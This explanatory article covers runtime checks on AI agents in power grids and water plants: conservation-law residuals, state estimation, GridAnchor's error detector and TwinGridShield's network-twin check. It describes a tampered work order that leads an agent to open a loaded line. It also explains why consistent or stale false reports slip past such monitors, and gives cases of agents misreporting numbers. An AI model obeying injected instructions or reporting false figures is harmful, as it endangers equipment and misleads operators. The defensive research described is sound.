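# Physical laws and limits as runtime checks on AI agents in infrastructure

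## Agents in infrastructure and the limits a check can enforce

Power grids, waterworks and cooling plants already run largely under automatic control, and engineers are now developing agents, programs that choose actions by themselves, to take over more of the decisions. Some agents are control policies that developers train by trial and error in a simulator, a method known as reinforcement learning. Others are large language models, the technology behind chatbots, that are allowed to run engineering software. Both kinds make mistakes that nobody can fully predict. One response is the runtime check, a separate program that tests an agent's output during operation, before it takes effect, and blocks or corrects it if it fails.

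Infrastructure is a promising place for such checks because engineers know the physics of their plants in detail. For example, water that flows into a pipe junction has to flow out, and a power line that carries too much current heats up and sags. A computer can check the flow and the current without knowing why the agent chose an action.

### The control loop

A plant under automatic control runs in a loop. Sensors measure some quantities, such as flows, voltages and tank levels. Software uses these noisy, incomplete readings to compute a state estimate, which is a best guess at what the whole plant is doing. A controller compares the estimate with what the operators want and picks an action. An actuator, such as a valve, pump or circuit breaker, carries out the action, and the sensors measure how the plant responds. An agent can replace the controller or set targets for simpler controllers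 to follow. It can also stay outside the loop and recommend actions that a person accepts or ignores.

Swissgrid, which runs Switzerland's transmission grid, uses software to help keep generation and consumption in balance. The two have to match for the grid's frequency to stay at 50 hertz, but forecasts of weather and demand are never exactly right, so Swissgrid makes up the difference with control energy, reserve power that it buys on a market. Swissgrid's *Optimizer Autopilot* describes a program of the same name that continuously monitors the balance, evaluates the data and activates control energy in the cheapest suitable market. Swissgrid draws first on the reserve that operators traditionally activated by hand and keeps the automatic reserve for critical situations. Choosing between the two under time pressure had overtaxed the control room.

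*K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant* (Shin, 2025) describes how K-water, South Korea's state water company, automated coagulant dosing. Coagulant makes fine dirt in raw water clump together and settle, and the right dose changes with the water. Sensors measure temperature, acidity, turbidity and electrical conductivity. One model sorts the water into one of ten types, regression models predict the dose, and the plant injects it. The models run every one to five minutes. Operators who worked from laboratory tests and reference tables needed more than half an hour to respond to a sudden change.

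### Which agents exist, and what they touch

Much of the reinforcement-learning research on grids concerns topology control, which means opening and closing switches to change how power flows over the lines. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) traces much of this research to Learning to Run a Power Network, a series of competitions that the French grid operator RTE began in 2019. The competitors' policies run in a simulator called Grid2Op, which advances in five-minute steps. At each step the policy receives the state of the grid and picks an action, such as disconnecting a line or splitting a substation into two electrically separate nodes, and the simulator returns the next state and a reward. Switching is attractive because it costs almost nothing, whereas paying power stations to change their output is expensive. But switching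 is hard to optimize by conventional means, since the number of possible switch settings grows very rapidly with the size of the grid.

The language-model systems are newer and do a different job. *GridMind* (Jin, Kim and Kwon, 2025) describes an early prototype that lets an engineer type a request, such as raising the load at one node. The model plans the steps, calls a conventional solver for every number and explains the result. *Grid-Agent* (2025) presents a system that looks for ways to clear violations such as overloads, tries them in a sandbox and rolls back the ones that fail. Sources describe a third system, PowerAgent, differently. Tsybina, Konjicija and Peles (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Power Systems*, list it among five grid-specific agents they could find as of June 2026, with tests on networks of 4, 7 and 34 buses (a bus is a node of the grid). *Human-Supervised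 Artificial Intelligence Researchers in Electric Power Systems* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a conceptual architecture and roadmap whose effectiveness still needs validation.

*TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) classes GridMind, Grid-Agent and PowerAgent as systems that execute actions. They do, but the published tests ran on model networks, none larger than 300 buses in the table that Tsybina and colleagues compiled. Tsybina and colleagues also point out that the standard cases used to test GridMind have practically unlimited transmission capacity. No line can overload on such a network, so success there is little evidence of how an agent behaves when lines are nearly full.

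Tsybina and colleagues built a generic agent from the features that the published systems share. They gave it six tasks of rising difficulty on grids of 100 to 100,000 buses, with ten attempts at each task. It solved only the two easiest tasks, and only on the grids of 100 and 1,000 buses. The agent failed on the larger grids mostly because of slow code around the solver, and the team says a newer version can handle 10,000 buses. More important for runtime checks, the language model sometimes picked the wrong numbers out of the solver's output, or reasoned wrongly from them, even when the solver had worked correctly.

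The programs that act on real equipment in late 2026 are simpler. According to Steiner's *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*, control-room staff at Swissgrid were sceptical of the Autopilot prototype and hardly used it, and the company turned it from an advisory tool into a fully automatic system between January and May 2025. Operators keep an overview and regularly review the results. K-water's dosing system uses random forests, nearest-neighbour methods and similar predictors, each of which produces a narrow output such as a dose or a valve opening. Shin reports that 43 plants have the technology. The South Korean city of Daejeon scheduled its own automatic coagulant system for full operation from May 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Daejeon Waterworks Headquarters Begins Full Operation of AI-Based Automatic Coagulant Injection System*.

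People still make the switching decisions on transmission grids. Britain's system operator, NESO, surveyed the field in autumn 2025. Its *Network Topology Optimisation* counts tools in partial use at 13 grid operators, but finds them confined to test environments or limited control-room support and not integrated into the systems that operators use to monitor and switch the grid. Most of these tools use conventional optimization, and only a handful of operators have begun to try machine learning. A typical example is the Dutch operator TenneT's program, which Viebahn, Kop and colleagues describe in *GridOptions Tool*. It takes about an hour on the evening before to compute switching plans for nine substations and narrows them down to 20 or 30, from which a human operator chooses. A talk in the September 2026 programme of LF Energy (2026), an open-source energy organization, still presented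 reinforcement-learning agents trained on a benchmark network as decision support.

Language-model agents have entered the same advisory role. Eurelectric's *Enline* (2026) describes an assistant that runs the control room's analysis tools and briefs the operator. Wilden's *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (2026) reports that utilities use AI for work such as forecasting demand and setting maintenance priorities, and that outputs nobody can audit hold back wider use. Neither Rafy nor Tsybina and colleagues list a language-model agent that has switched equipment on a live grid. Most of the direct evidence about how grid agents fail, and how well checks catch those failures, therefore comes from simulation.

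### Physical laws, equipment limits and operating rules

Meng and colleagues at China Southern Power Grid's research institute warn that a fluent answer from a language model may violate circuit laws, overlook equipment limits or leave out the security requirements that apply after a fault. A check has to treat these three kinds of error differently.

A physical law always holds in the plant. Mass and energy do not appear or vanish, and the currents flowing into a node of a circuit equal the currents flowing out. The plant can exceed an equipment limit, but with harmful effects. A transmission line that carries more than its rating for a while heats up, sags towards the ground and may suffer permanent damage. Voltage bands work in the same way. People choose operating rules, which are stricter still. The best-known one in power grids, N-1, requires the grid to be able to lose any single element,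 such as a line or a generator, without breaking a limit anywhere else.

For example, two identical parallel lines, each rated at 100 megawatts, might be the only link between a power station and a town. If each carries 70 megawatts, every circuit law holds and both lines are well within their ratings. But the grid breaks the N-1 rule, because if a storm takes out one line, the other has to carry 140 megawatts. At 40 megawatts each, the grid also meets the N-1 rule, because either line could carry the full 80.

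Van der Sar and colleagues name three constraints that grid operators must always respect: keep lines within their thermal limits, keep voltage in a safe range, and balance generation and load. The third is a limit, though the word "balance" can obscure how it differs from the law of conservation of energy. Energy is conserved in a grid whatever the operator does. If consumption exceeds the power that generators take in from steam or water, the shortfall comes from the kinetic energy of the spinning machines, which slow down, and the frequency drops. The operator has to maintain a balance at 50 hertz, a target the grid can miss.

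Conservation laws can be used to check the numbers an agent reports, but screening its commands for violations is pointless because no action can violate these laws. Suppose an agent reports that over the past hour 500 cubic metres of water flowed into a tank, 450 flowed out, and the level rose by 20 centimetres. If the tank has a surface area of 100 square metres, the rise in level implies a gain of 20 cubic metres, but the flows imply a gain of 50. The mismatch shows that something in the report or the model behind it is wrong. A meter may be faulty, water may be leaking through a path the model leaves out, someone may have entered the wrong surface area, or the agent may have made up a number. The check cannot distinguish between these causes.

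This use of physics suits language models because they have no built-in mechanism that enforces physical laws, and they write correct and incorrect values with equal confidence (Rojas, Albassam and colleagues, 2026). Their paper, *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, proposes that a number should reach the operator only if it comes from a trusted solver and passes an explicit test. GridMind already runs a test of this sort before the model may interpret a solution. The software confirms that the solver converged and that power balances at the nodes to within a ten-thousandth of the reference unit.

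Passing a power-balance test shows only that the numbers are consistent with each other. A plan can pass even if it overloads a line or correctly solves the wrong problem. In an experiment by Tsybina and colleagues, an agent built on a DeepSeek model left out part of the specified load in five of ten attempts. It noticed the omission and tried again, but a fault in the software's cache returned the old results. Those results would probably have passed any power-balance test, because they described a consistent grid, though not the one specified in the task.

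Checks on limits test the agent's actions, whereas checks on physical laws test the readings. A command to open one of two lines that carry 70 megawatts each breaks no physical law, and the plant will carry it out. To find the danger, a check has to predict the state that the command would produce and compare it with the ratings, the voltage band and any operating rules that apply. Conservation laws are still part of the model that makes the prediction. A program needs both kinds of check, because one that tests only laws lets dangerous commands through, and one that tests only limits can approve an action based on false readings.

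The term "invariant" is confusing here because it has two meanings. Programmers use it for a condition that must hold at every moment. Rafy's "invariants", for example, include line ratings, generator limits and caps on how much load an operator may cut. These are equipment limits and operating rules, and a grid can break every one of them. In control theory, an invariant set is a set of states that a system never leaves once inside. A state can satisfy a condition in the programmer's sense yet lie outside any invariant set that would keep the condition true. Suppose the tank's inlet valve takes ten minutes to close, and in that time 60 cubic metres more flow in than can flow out, raising the level by 60 centimetres. If the water is 30 centimetres below the brim and the valve is wide open, the condition "no overflow" holds, but the tank will overflow whatever the agent does next.

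### Why a well-formed command can still do harm

A command to open one of the two parallel lines supplying a town is safe on a night when each carries 40 megawatts. The next evening, when each carries 70, the same command from the same account, naming the same real equipment, overloads the remaining line. The command's safety depends on the state of the grid, which is not in its text. Protective relays, which automatically disconnect overloaded equipment, may save the line, but then the town loses its supply. In a grid with more routes, a disconnection shifts the flow onto other lines and can start a cascade of failures.

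Rafy calls an agent's failure to see such consequences action blindness, and gives an example of how an attacker could exploit it. The attacker changes a work order to include an instruction to open a heavily loaded line to clear a diagnostic code. The agent reads the order as part of its normal work and issues a correctly formatted command. Permissions do not stop the command, because the agent may well need the authority to switch that line at other times. A schema check does not stop it either, because it confirms only that the command has the right fields and types of values. A text filter might catch the tampered order if the wording looks suspicious, but an attacker can rephrase it, and if the agent miscalculates without any tampering, there is no suspicious wording to find.

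Rafy's proposal, TwinGridShield, computes the effect of each command in a model of the grid before releasing it. Such a check works the same way whether a bad command came from an attacker, a misread document or an arithmetic error. It does not replace the other defences, because it cannot keep confidential data from leaking or determine whether an operator had a legitimate reason to request a physically harmless action.

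### Checks at run time, penalties in training and tests before deployment

Developers can also bring limits into an agent's training, and it is easy to mistake this for enforcement. Reinforcement learning looks for a policy π that maximizes the expected discounted return,

V_π(s) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) | s₀ = s ],

where r is the reward for taking action a in state s, and γ, a factor of at most 1, makes later rewards count for less. To discourage overloads, a developer can subtract a penalty λ from the reward whenever one occurs. But the formula contains an average. If an action brings an extra reward g and causes an overload with probability p, it still pays whenever g is larger than λp. With a penalty of 1,000 and a probability of one in a thousand, any gain above 1 is enough. Raising the penalty makes such bargains rarer without ruling them out, and the policy learns about overloads only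 from situations that the simulator happened to produce.

Developers train language models on human preferences so that they become more helpful and refuse unsafe requests. Rojas and colleagues note that this training does not by itself ensure correct numbers or respect for constraints. Meng and colleagues point out that writing the limits into the prompt does not replace numerical checks either.

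Testing before deployment measures how often an agent goes wrong on a chosen set of cases. The DeepSeek agent, for example, succeeded in five of ten attempts at the same task. That success rate helps an operator decide whether to use the agent, but it cannot show whether a particular answer is correct. A test suite also cannot include every combination of weather, outages and demand that a grid will face.

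A runtime check tests one command at a time against the present state of the plant. Researchers often call these checks shields when they put them around learning agents. The check still applies if the agent is badly trained or under an attacker's influence, provided the agent has no other route to the actuators. But the check depends on the state estimate, the plant model and the list of limits being right at that moment, and it has to finish before the action is due.

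## Using conservation laws to test the numbers an agent reports

Conservation of mass provides a simple check on an agent that runs a tank. Inflow minus outflow must equal the rate at which the stored volume changes. For a tank with a constant surface area A, water level L, inflow Q_in and outflow Q_out, this physical law is

A · dL/dt = Q_in − Q_out.

A runtime check puts the reported numbers into the equation and computes the residual, the amount by which they fail to satisfy it:

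r = Q_in − Q_out − A · ΔL/Δt,

where ΔL is the change in level over a time Δt.

Suppose a tank has a surface area of 50 square metres, and an agent reports an inflow of 120 cubic metres an hour, an outflow of 100 and a steady level. The surplus of 20 cubic metres an hour must raise the level by 0.4 metres an hour. The agent reports no rise, so the residual is 20 cubic metres an hour.

### How large a residual has to be

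GridMind's power-balance test can use a tolerance of a ten-thousandth because it compares a solver's output with the solver's own equations. Meter readings never agree that closely. If each flow meter in the tank example has a standard error of 2%, the inflow is uncertain by 2.4 cubic metres an hour and the outflow by 2.0. If those errors are independent, the residual for a correct report varies around zero with a standard deviation of √(2.4² + 2.0²), or about 3.1. A residual of 20 is about 6.4 standard deviations from zero, which is much too far to be explained by chance.

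Smaller discrepancies are harder to detect. With an alarm threshold of three standard deviations, random error alone triggers an alarm in about one test in 370, or about four times a day for a check that runs every minute. At that threshold, the check also misses any discrepancy below about 9 cubic metres an hour, nearly 8% of the inflow.

The calculation also ignores error in the level gauge, which is reasonable over an hour but not over a minute. If each level reading has a standard error of 1 centimetre, the difference between two readings is uncertain by 1.4 centimetres, or 0.7 cubic metres of water. Over a minute, that corresponds to 42 cubic metres an hour, twice the discrepancy the check is meant to detect. A balance test on a large tank therefore needs a longer interval to give a useful result, and an agent that acts every minute will have acted many times by then.

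A large residual also does not prove that the agent is wrong, since a leak of 20 cubic metres an hour produces the same residual. The difference often does not matter for a check that can hold back an agent's actions, because the agent should not keep pumping if it has misread the level or if the tank has a leak it does not know about.

### Results from water testbeds

The best measurements of how much such checks catch come from Secure Water Treatment (SWaT), a small working purification plant that the Singapore University of Technology and Design makes available for security research. The plant has six stages and 51 sensors and actuators. The published data cover seven days of normal operation and four days when researchers staged 36 attacks.

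Nijsse, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Attested Federated Learning*, had a program learn the plant's balance equations from the normal record. They wanted to keep corrupted data out of the training of a shared intrusion detector, but they also counted how many of the staged attacks the equations could reveal. For each tank, the program fits

ΔL = Σⱼ aⱼFⱼ + c,

where ΔL is the change in level over five seconds, the Fⱼ are the metered flows, and the coefficients aⱼ come out close to ±Δt/A, as the physical law requires. The constant c absorbs unmetered losses and sensor bias. This is convenient, but if a tank was already leaking during the calibration period, the leak becomes part of what the check considers normal. The team sets the alarm threshold at 1.5 times the residual that only one normal reading in a thousand exceeds, so it does not have to assume any particular distribution of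 errors.

The program also learns how flows depend on actuators. For example, a running pump passes about its usual flow, and a stopped pump passes none. These relationships are less reliable than conservation of mass, because a worn pump can deliver less than usual even when the report is correct.

In one recorded attack, a tank's level reading fell steadily while the flow meters showed the tank filling, and the residual went far outside its tolerance. With five rules (three couplings and two balances), the check caught 12 of 35 attacks. The team counted 35 attacks instead of 36 because of how it separated them in the record. With nine rules, the check caught 20, and the share of normal readings that broke a rule rose only from 0.21% to 0.36%.

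Both counts somewhat overstate how well the method works. The team loosened its criteria for accepting rules after the five-rule set missed a ten-hour attack on the filtration stage, so the nine-rule set was partly tuned to the attacks used to evaluate it. The team also counts an attack as caught if more than 1% of its readings break a rule, which can be determined only after the attack ends. At one reading every five seconds, 0.36% is about 60 suspicious readings on a normal day, and an operator would not tolerate an alarm for each. Nijsse and colleagues say that screening training data is easier than detection during operation.

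These checks miss attacks mostly because meters are missing. An audit by Geumhwan Cho, which Nijsse and colleagues cite, found that learned rules flagged only 13 to 16 of the 36 SWaT attacks. The others affected stages without meters or stayed within normal noise. On WADI, a water distribution testbed, the program found seven couplings but no reliable balance. Mass was conserved there too, but consumer demand had no meter, so the researchers could not write an equation in which every term was measured. The program caught 3 of 14 attacks.

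A missing term can also make a sound equation look useless. *INVARLLM* (2024) describes a method that uses a language model to help find such relations and a statistical test of cause and effect to accept or reject them. On SWaT, one candidate scored 0.348, below the acceptance threshold of 0.386. Adding the flows through other connected pipes raised the score to 0.712.

Some learned rules are logical conditions rather than balances. In *A Systematic Framework to Generate Invariants for Anomaly Detection*, Feng, Palleti and colleagues (2019) search plant logs for rules of the form "whenever X holds, Y holds" that have no exception in the log. For example, a pump must be running if the tank before it is full, the tank after it is low and the valve between them is open. On two water testbeds, their rules detected anomalies better than rules written by engineers. At the same rate of false alarms,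 they also detected anomalies better than a model that predicts each reading and raises an alarm when the prediction is far off.

These authors call all such rules invariants, but the pump rule is an operating rule, not a physical law. It describes how the existing controllers run the plant, so it is useful for noticing a fault under those controllers. It is risky as a check on a new agent, which may find a better pumping schedule and break the rule without doing anything wrong. A mass balance avoids this problem because it holds no matter who or what runs the pumps.

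### Power balance and state estimation

A node in a power grid stores no energy, so the power flowing in must equal the power flowing out at every moment. Power must also balance across a whole feeder, the part of a distribution grid supplied from one substation. The power entering at the substation equals local demand plus losses, minus local generation. Grid equations overlap much more than those of a single tank, and there are usually more measurements than unknowns. Grid operators have long used the extra measurements to find faulty meters.

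The method is called state estimation. The unknown state x consists of the voltage magnitude and angle at every bus. Each measurement zᵢ is related to it by zᵢ = hᵢ(x) + rᵢ, where the function hᵢ comes from the circuit laws and rᵢ is the residual. As Aghamolki, Miao and Fan (2018) explain in *SOCP Convex Relaxation-Based Simultaneous State Estimation and Bad Data Identification*, the usual estimator picks the state that minimizes

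J(x) = Σᵢ (rᵢ/σᵢ)²,

where σᵢ is the standard error of meter i. An accurate meter thus has more influence than a poor one.

Two tests follow. If the meter errors are Gaussian, the minimum of J follows a chi-square distribution, and a value above a set threshold shows that some measurement is bad, according to *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks* (2020). To find out which one, the operator compares the residuals with each other. This needs some care, because the fit is pulled towards some measurements more than others. *Linear State Estimation and Bad Data Detection for Power Systems* (2020) gives the covariance matrix of the residuals as

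Ω = R − H(HᵀR⁻¹H)⁻¹Hᵀ,

where R contains the variances of the meter errors and H describes how each measurement depends on the state. Dividing each residual by the square root of its entry on the diagonal of Ω puts them all on the same scale. If the largest exceeds a threshold, the program removes that measurement, estimates the state again and repeats until nothing stands out.

A single node illustrates both tests. A generator feeds 100 megawatts into it, and lines A and B each carry 50 megawatts away, with negligible losses. There are four meters, each with a standard error of 2 megawatts: one on the generator, one at each end of line A, and one on line B. One of the meters on line A reads 60 megawatts, and the other three meters are exactly right. The best fit puts 54 megawatts on line A and 48 on line B, which gives a J of 15. With four measurements and two unknown flows, J would exceed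 9.2 by chance only 1% of the time, so something is wrong. The normalized residuals are 3.9 for the faulty meter, 2.6 for the other meter on line A, and 1.6 for each of the remaining two. With a threshold of 3, the program removes the faulty meter, and the other three then agree exactly.

Without the second meter on line A, the readings would still fail to add up by 10 megawatts, and the chi-square test would still detect the error. But all three normalized residuals would be 2.9, so they wouldn't show which meter was faulty. Locating an error takes more than the one surplus measurement needed to detect it.

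### GridAnchor and its chain of agents

Classical bad-data tests look for faulty meters, but an agent can produce a false number from good readings, and another agent can then act on it. *GridAnchor* (Bahi and Masrur, 2026) studies this case with a chain of three agents that control a simulated rural feeder in 15-minute steps. A forecaster predicts the load and the available renewable power at every bus. An estimator combines the forecast with the measurements and reports the voltage at every bus. A dispatcher reads both messages and decides, for each of six zones, how much to charge or discharge the batteries and how much renewable output to curtail (discard). It also reports the highest voltage it predicts and the total power it is curtailing. The dispatcher is a language model with only 0.83 million parameters, trained from scratch to imitate an expert controller.

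The feeder has 97 buses at 20 kilovolts, with 45.7 megawatts of renewable capacity and a peak load of only 10.6 megawatts. Engineers express voltage "per unit", as a fraction of its nominal value, and the equipment here is limited to the range 0.95 to 1.05. Without control, at least one bus goes outside that range in 31% of the steps.

The team planted eight types of error in the agents' messages, including invented values, wrong units, reversed signs, values swapped between two places, stale messages, slow drifts and stated consequences that do not match the action. A planted error counts as a "hallucination" only if it exceeds a tolerance, such as 0.01 per unit for a voltage.

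The check, GridAnchor, first computes residuals. It compares each reported voltage with the voltage that the forecast implies under a simplified power flow model and, at the 16 buses that have meters, with the meter reading. For the feeder as a whole, it compares the measured power at the substation with the sum of the forecast loads and generation plus losses. Other residuals measure how far a number has moved since the last step, whether the values at different buses fit their usual pattern, and whether the dispatcher's two statements follow from its action. A small neural network then turns the residuals into one suspicion score per reported number.

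The threshold comes from calibration. The team runs the system on 39 days set aside for the purpose and records the scores s₁, …, sₙ of numbers known to be correct. For a new number with score s, the check computes

p = (1 + number of sᵢ ≥ s) / (n + 1),

which is roughly the share of correct numbers that looked at least as suspicious. There is a separate calibration for each of six kinds of number, and a standard correction takes account of the many tests in each step. In steps without planted errors the false-alarm rate was 5.07% for a target of 5%. During an error, though, 16.7% of the correct numbers in the same step also fell below the 5% threshold, because a wrong number spoils the equations it shares with its neighbours. When the check did flag something, an average of 85% of the flagged numbers were in fact correct. It is much better at telling that a message is bad than at telling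 which number in it is bad.

### How well GridAnchor detects errors

Bahi and Masrur measure detection by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of alarms that are justified, recall is the share of faulty messages that the check finds, and the area combines the two over all possible thresholds. A perfect detector scores 1, while random guessing would score about 0.04 here because 3.7% of the scored messages were faulty.

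GridAnchor scored 0.967 on the estimator's messages and 0.905 on the dispatcher's, where the best of six competing detectors scored 0.940 and 0.739. The power flow ties the numbers in these messages most tightly to the measurements. On forecasts, GridAnchor scored 0.856, below the 0.986 of a self-consistency check that runs five independently trained forecasters and looks for disagreement. Over all messages, GridAnchor's 0.846 was not significantly different from the 0.837 of an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce normal messages and reproduces abnormal ones badly.

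Part of GridAnchor's score comes from its training labels, which reflect the tolerances. The competing detectors don't use these tolerances, so they raise alarms over planted changes too small to count. When the team gave the self-consistency check the same tolerances, it scored 0.874. The physics residuals also help. Without them, the score of GridAnchor's network fell from 0.875 to 0.773 in a single training run.

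GridAnchor's results are weaker when broken down by error type. It scored 0.224 on stale messages, 0.438 on drifts and 0.577 on statements that did not match the action, while the self-consistency check scored above 0.931 on every type. The comparison favours the self-consistency check because it leaves out the harmless small changes that cause that check's false alarms, but 0.224 is still a poor score.

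The agents also made mistakes that nobody had planted. The forecaster exceeded the tolerance on 0.46% of its load predictions, and GridAnchor flagged only 27% of those. But it caught all 18 cases in which the dispatcher misstated how much power it was curtailing. The headline scores exclude these errors. When the team included them, GridAnchor's score dropped to 0.457 and the autoencoder's to 0.489.

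### Repairing an action

When GridAnchor flags a number, it works down the chain. It replaces suspicious forecasts by the last values that passed, runs the estimator again, replaces any voltages that still look wrong by its own reconstruction, and asks the dispatcher for a new decision. If the new decision also fails, the check repairs it. It looks for the action u closest to the dispatcher's proposal such that every predicted voltage v(u) satisfies

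0.95 + m ≤ v(u) ≤ 1.05 − m.

The margin m allows for errors in the prediction. The team first estimated these errors using correct voltage estimates, which gave a margin of 0.0017. In operation, this covered only 33% of the actual errors at repaired steps, because repairs happen when something has gone wrong, and that is also when the voltage estimate is least accurate. The team then measured the errors at steps GridAnchor had actually repaired, which raised the margin to 0.0067. On the test days, the new margin covered 95.6% of the errors at repaired steps, against a target of 95%, but it covered only 84% during errors in the forecaster or estimator.

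In the closed-loop test, the agents' actions change the simulated feeder. The team ran 16 days three times, with about 126 planted errors per run. All the detectors in the table used GridAnchor's repair procedure and margin, but the safety filter adjusts every action to fit the limits without looking for errors first. The network-twin check simulates the power flow that the forecast and the action imply.

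| Method | Bus-steps outside the voltage band (%) | Energy curtailed (MWh) | Faulty actions carried out per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.0700 | 30.1 | 37.7 |
| Plausibility rules | 0.0022 | 38.7 | 0.0 |
| State estimation with bad-data tests | 0.0002 | 32.2 | 0.0 |
| Isolation forest (outlier detector) | 0.0054 | 33.9 | 9.7 |
| Autoencoder | 0.0119 | 38.8 | 6.3 |
| Self-consistency | 0.0009 | 40.1 | 0.3 |
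| Network-twin check | 0.0002 | 32.2 | 0.0 |
| Safety filter on every action | 0.0000 | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| GridAnchor | 0.0000 | 32.7 | 0.0 |
| Expert controller that knows the true state | 0.0000 | 30.0 | 0.0 |

A bus-step is one bus during one 15-minute step. A run has about 150,000 bus-steps, so 0.07% is around a hundred of them, and 0.0002% is one bus-step across all three runs. On this evidence, GridAnchor's learned detector adds very little to the classical bad-data tests once both use the same repair procedure. None of the differences between GridAnchor and the other detectors is statistically significant over 16 days. Much of the improvement seems to come from the repair procedure and its margin. In one run without the margin, 0.0141% of bus-steps left the band even though GridAnchor was still detecting errors.

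Detection does save energy. The safety filter and GridAnchor both prevented every violation, but the filter curtailed 50.0 megawatt-hours and GridAnchor curtailed 32.7. The expert had to curtail 30.0, so the filter wasted 20.0 megawatt-hours, about seven times GridAnchor's 2.7. The filter applied the tightened limits at every step, whereas GridAnchor repaired the action at only 6.4% of steps.

Of 257 errors planted early in the chain, in the forecaster and the estimator, only 3 led to an unsafe action. The worst incident came from a unit error in the dispatcher's own message, which pushed seven buses outside the voltage band, up to 1.067 per unit. With GridAnchor, the same step ended at 1.043 per unit. If only one message can be checked, it should be the last one before the actuators.

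These results come from a simulation with synthetic errors and a dispatcher far smaller than commercial language models. Detection rates from a simulator may not carry over to a plant. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) applied the same kinds of artificial disturbance to data from a simulated chemical process and from a real sodium facility. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, classical statistical detectors caught every instance of six out of seven disturbances on the simulator. Detection rates fell on the real plant's data, by amounts that varied widely between detectors. Detectors that did well on the simulator still tended to do better than the others on the plant, so the ranking in the table may carry over better than the percentages.

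### Errors that satisfy the equations

A residual reveals an error only if the faulty reading conflicts with other readings. In the four-meter example, suppose both meters on line A read 60 megawatts because a technician entered the same wrong scaling factor in each. The best fit is now 58 megawatts on line A and 46 on line B. The two faulty meters each have a normalized residual of 1.3, while the two good ones, on the generator and line B, each have 3.2. The program therefore removes a good meter, and the remaining three readings agree perfectly on a wrong result.

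Aghamolki and colleagues demonstrated this on a model grid with three buses. They added errors to two related measurements, the power flow on a line and the power injected at the bus where it ends. The largest-residual test found the errors when they contradicted each other but missed both when they agreed. Their alternative method estimates the state and the errors together, assuming that only a few measurements are wrong. It found the errors in both cases, but it depends on a weight that someone has to choose. In another test, it found the bad measurements with one weight and missed all of them with a weight ten times larger. Bahi and Masrur note that deliberately falsified data can also pass residual tests.

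Agents are prone to reporting wrong numbers that are consistent with each other, because they often compute several numbers from one wrong input. If an agent misreads the inflow of a tank and calculates the level from it, the two numbers will still balance. A balance test on the agent's own numbers then mostly checks its arithmetic. The test is much more useful if at least one term comes directly from a meter, bypassing the agent.

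A complete set of stale readings still satisfies every conservation law, because the readings were correct when they were taken. In GridAnchor's tests, the stale messages were an hour or a day old. Even comparing them directly with readings from 16 voltage meters revealed little, because conditions on a feeder often change little in an hour and can be similar at the same time on consecutive days.

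Some errors are also too small for a conservation check to detect. The average load on the simulated feeder peaks at about 110 kilowatts, so a forecast off by 10% at the peak is wrong by 11 kilowatts. If 5 megawatts flow through the substation, a 0.5% error in the meter there is 25 kilowatts, which is enough to hide the forecast error.

### Redundancy and memory

A second, independent source catches errors that physical laws cannot. The self-consistency check did best on forecasts because its five recomputed forecasts did not share the planted error. It did worse when the forecaster made a mistake of its own, because the other forecasters, trained on the same data, tended to make the same mistake. The check flagged only 19% of these natural errors, compared with 27% for GridAnchor. A different kind of model or an additional meter would probably be a better second source than four more forecasters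 trained on the same data. The self-consistency check took about 100 milliseconds per decision and GridAnchor took 4, both short compared with the 15-minute control step.

Summing the discrepancy over several hours helps catch small, persistent errors, because they add up while random errors partly cancel. Suppose the tank's reported flows are wrong by 5 cubic metres an hour. After one hour the discrepancy is only 1.6 standard deviations, too small to set off the alarm. After four hours the missing volume is 20 cubic metres, while the standard deviation of the random error, if the error is independent from hour to hour, has grown only to 6.2 cubic metres. The discrepancy is now 3.2 standard deviations and sets off the alarm. But permanent meter errors add up as well. An inflow meter that always reads 2% high would set off the same alarm by itself after about 16 hours, so a check that sums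 over many hours needs well-calibrated meters.

GridAnchor keeps a memory of the previous step, and its network has to learn from examples what a drift looks like. Leaving drifts out of the training data lowered its score on them from 0.902 to 0.237 in one run. Even with drifts included, the score ranged from 0.116 to 0.902 depending on the random seed, so the average of 0.438 is a poor guide to how well any one trained copy will detect them.

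Remembered values can also be a poor substitute for rejected ones. Bahi and Masrur tried replacing suspicious voltages with the last accepted ones, as they do with forecasts. But voltages change quickly when the agents act, so the old values were often far off. The repair margin therefore had to grow to 0.032 per unit, almost a third of the width of the permitted band. On the 12 validation days, the repaired actions then threw away 1,434 megawatt-hours of renewable energy, compared with 158 for the expert.

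## Testing a proposed grid action against network limits

Rafy's TwinGridShield design uses a network twin, a computer model of the grid's current state, to predict the effect of a command. It handles each command in five steps.

1. The agent fills in a typed command. It can change a generator's output, open a line, cut off part of the load at a bus, or do nothing. The software rejects a command that names a nonexistent line or contains a number outside the permitted range.
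2. The check copies the current state estimate, including the connected lines, the loads, the output of each generator and the equipment limits.
3. It applies the command to the copy and solves the power-flow equations, which give the flow on every line.
4. It compares the result with the limits. The grid must stay in one piece, every line and generator must stay within its limits, and the load cut off must stay below a cap.
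5. If the result meets every condition, the check releases the command. Otherwise it sends nothing to the equipment, lists the limits that the command would break, and hands the case to a human operator or a separately certified controller.

The agent has no credentials for the equipment, so it cannot bypass the check. TwinGridShield also keeps a log in which each entry includes a digital fingerprint of the one before, which makes changes to old entries detectable.

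The system can return the list of broken limits to the agent for another attempt. Rojas and colleagues propose a fixed number of retries, after which the system reports failure instead of making up a result. Their GridDebugAgent, which tries to repair grids that break limits after an outage, fixed 17 of 39 cases and reduced total violations by 52.3%. A cap on retries is also a safety measure, because an agent that keeps trying variations can end up with an action that breaks a limit in the real grid but not in the twin.

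### DC power flow on a three-bus grid

TwinGridShield predicts flows with DC power flow, a simplified model that, despite its name, describes an alternating-current grid. The voltage at each bus rises and falls 50 or 60 times a second, and power flows from buses where this wave is ahead to buses where it lags. If θᵢ is the angle by which the wave at bus i leads the wave at a reference bus, the flow on the line from bus i to bus j is

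fᵢⱼ = (θᵢ − θⱼ) / xᵢⱼ,

where xᵢⱼ is the line's reactance, the part of its opposition to alternating current that does not come from resistance. For the whole grid, the equations are

f = DAθ,

p = Aᵀf = AᵀDAθ.

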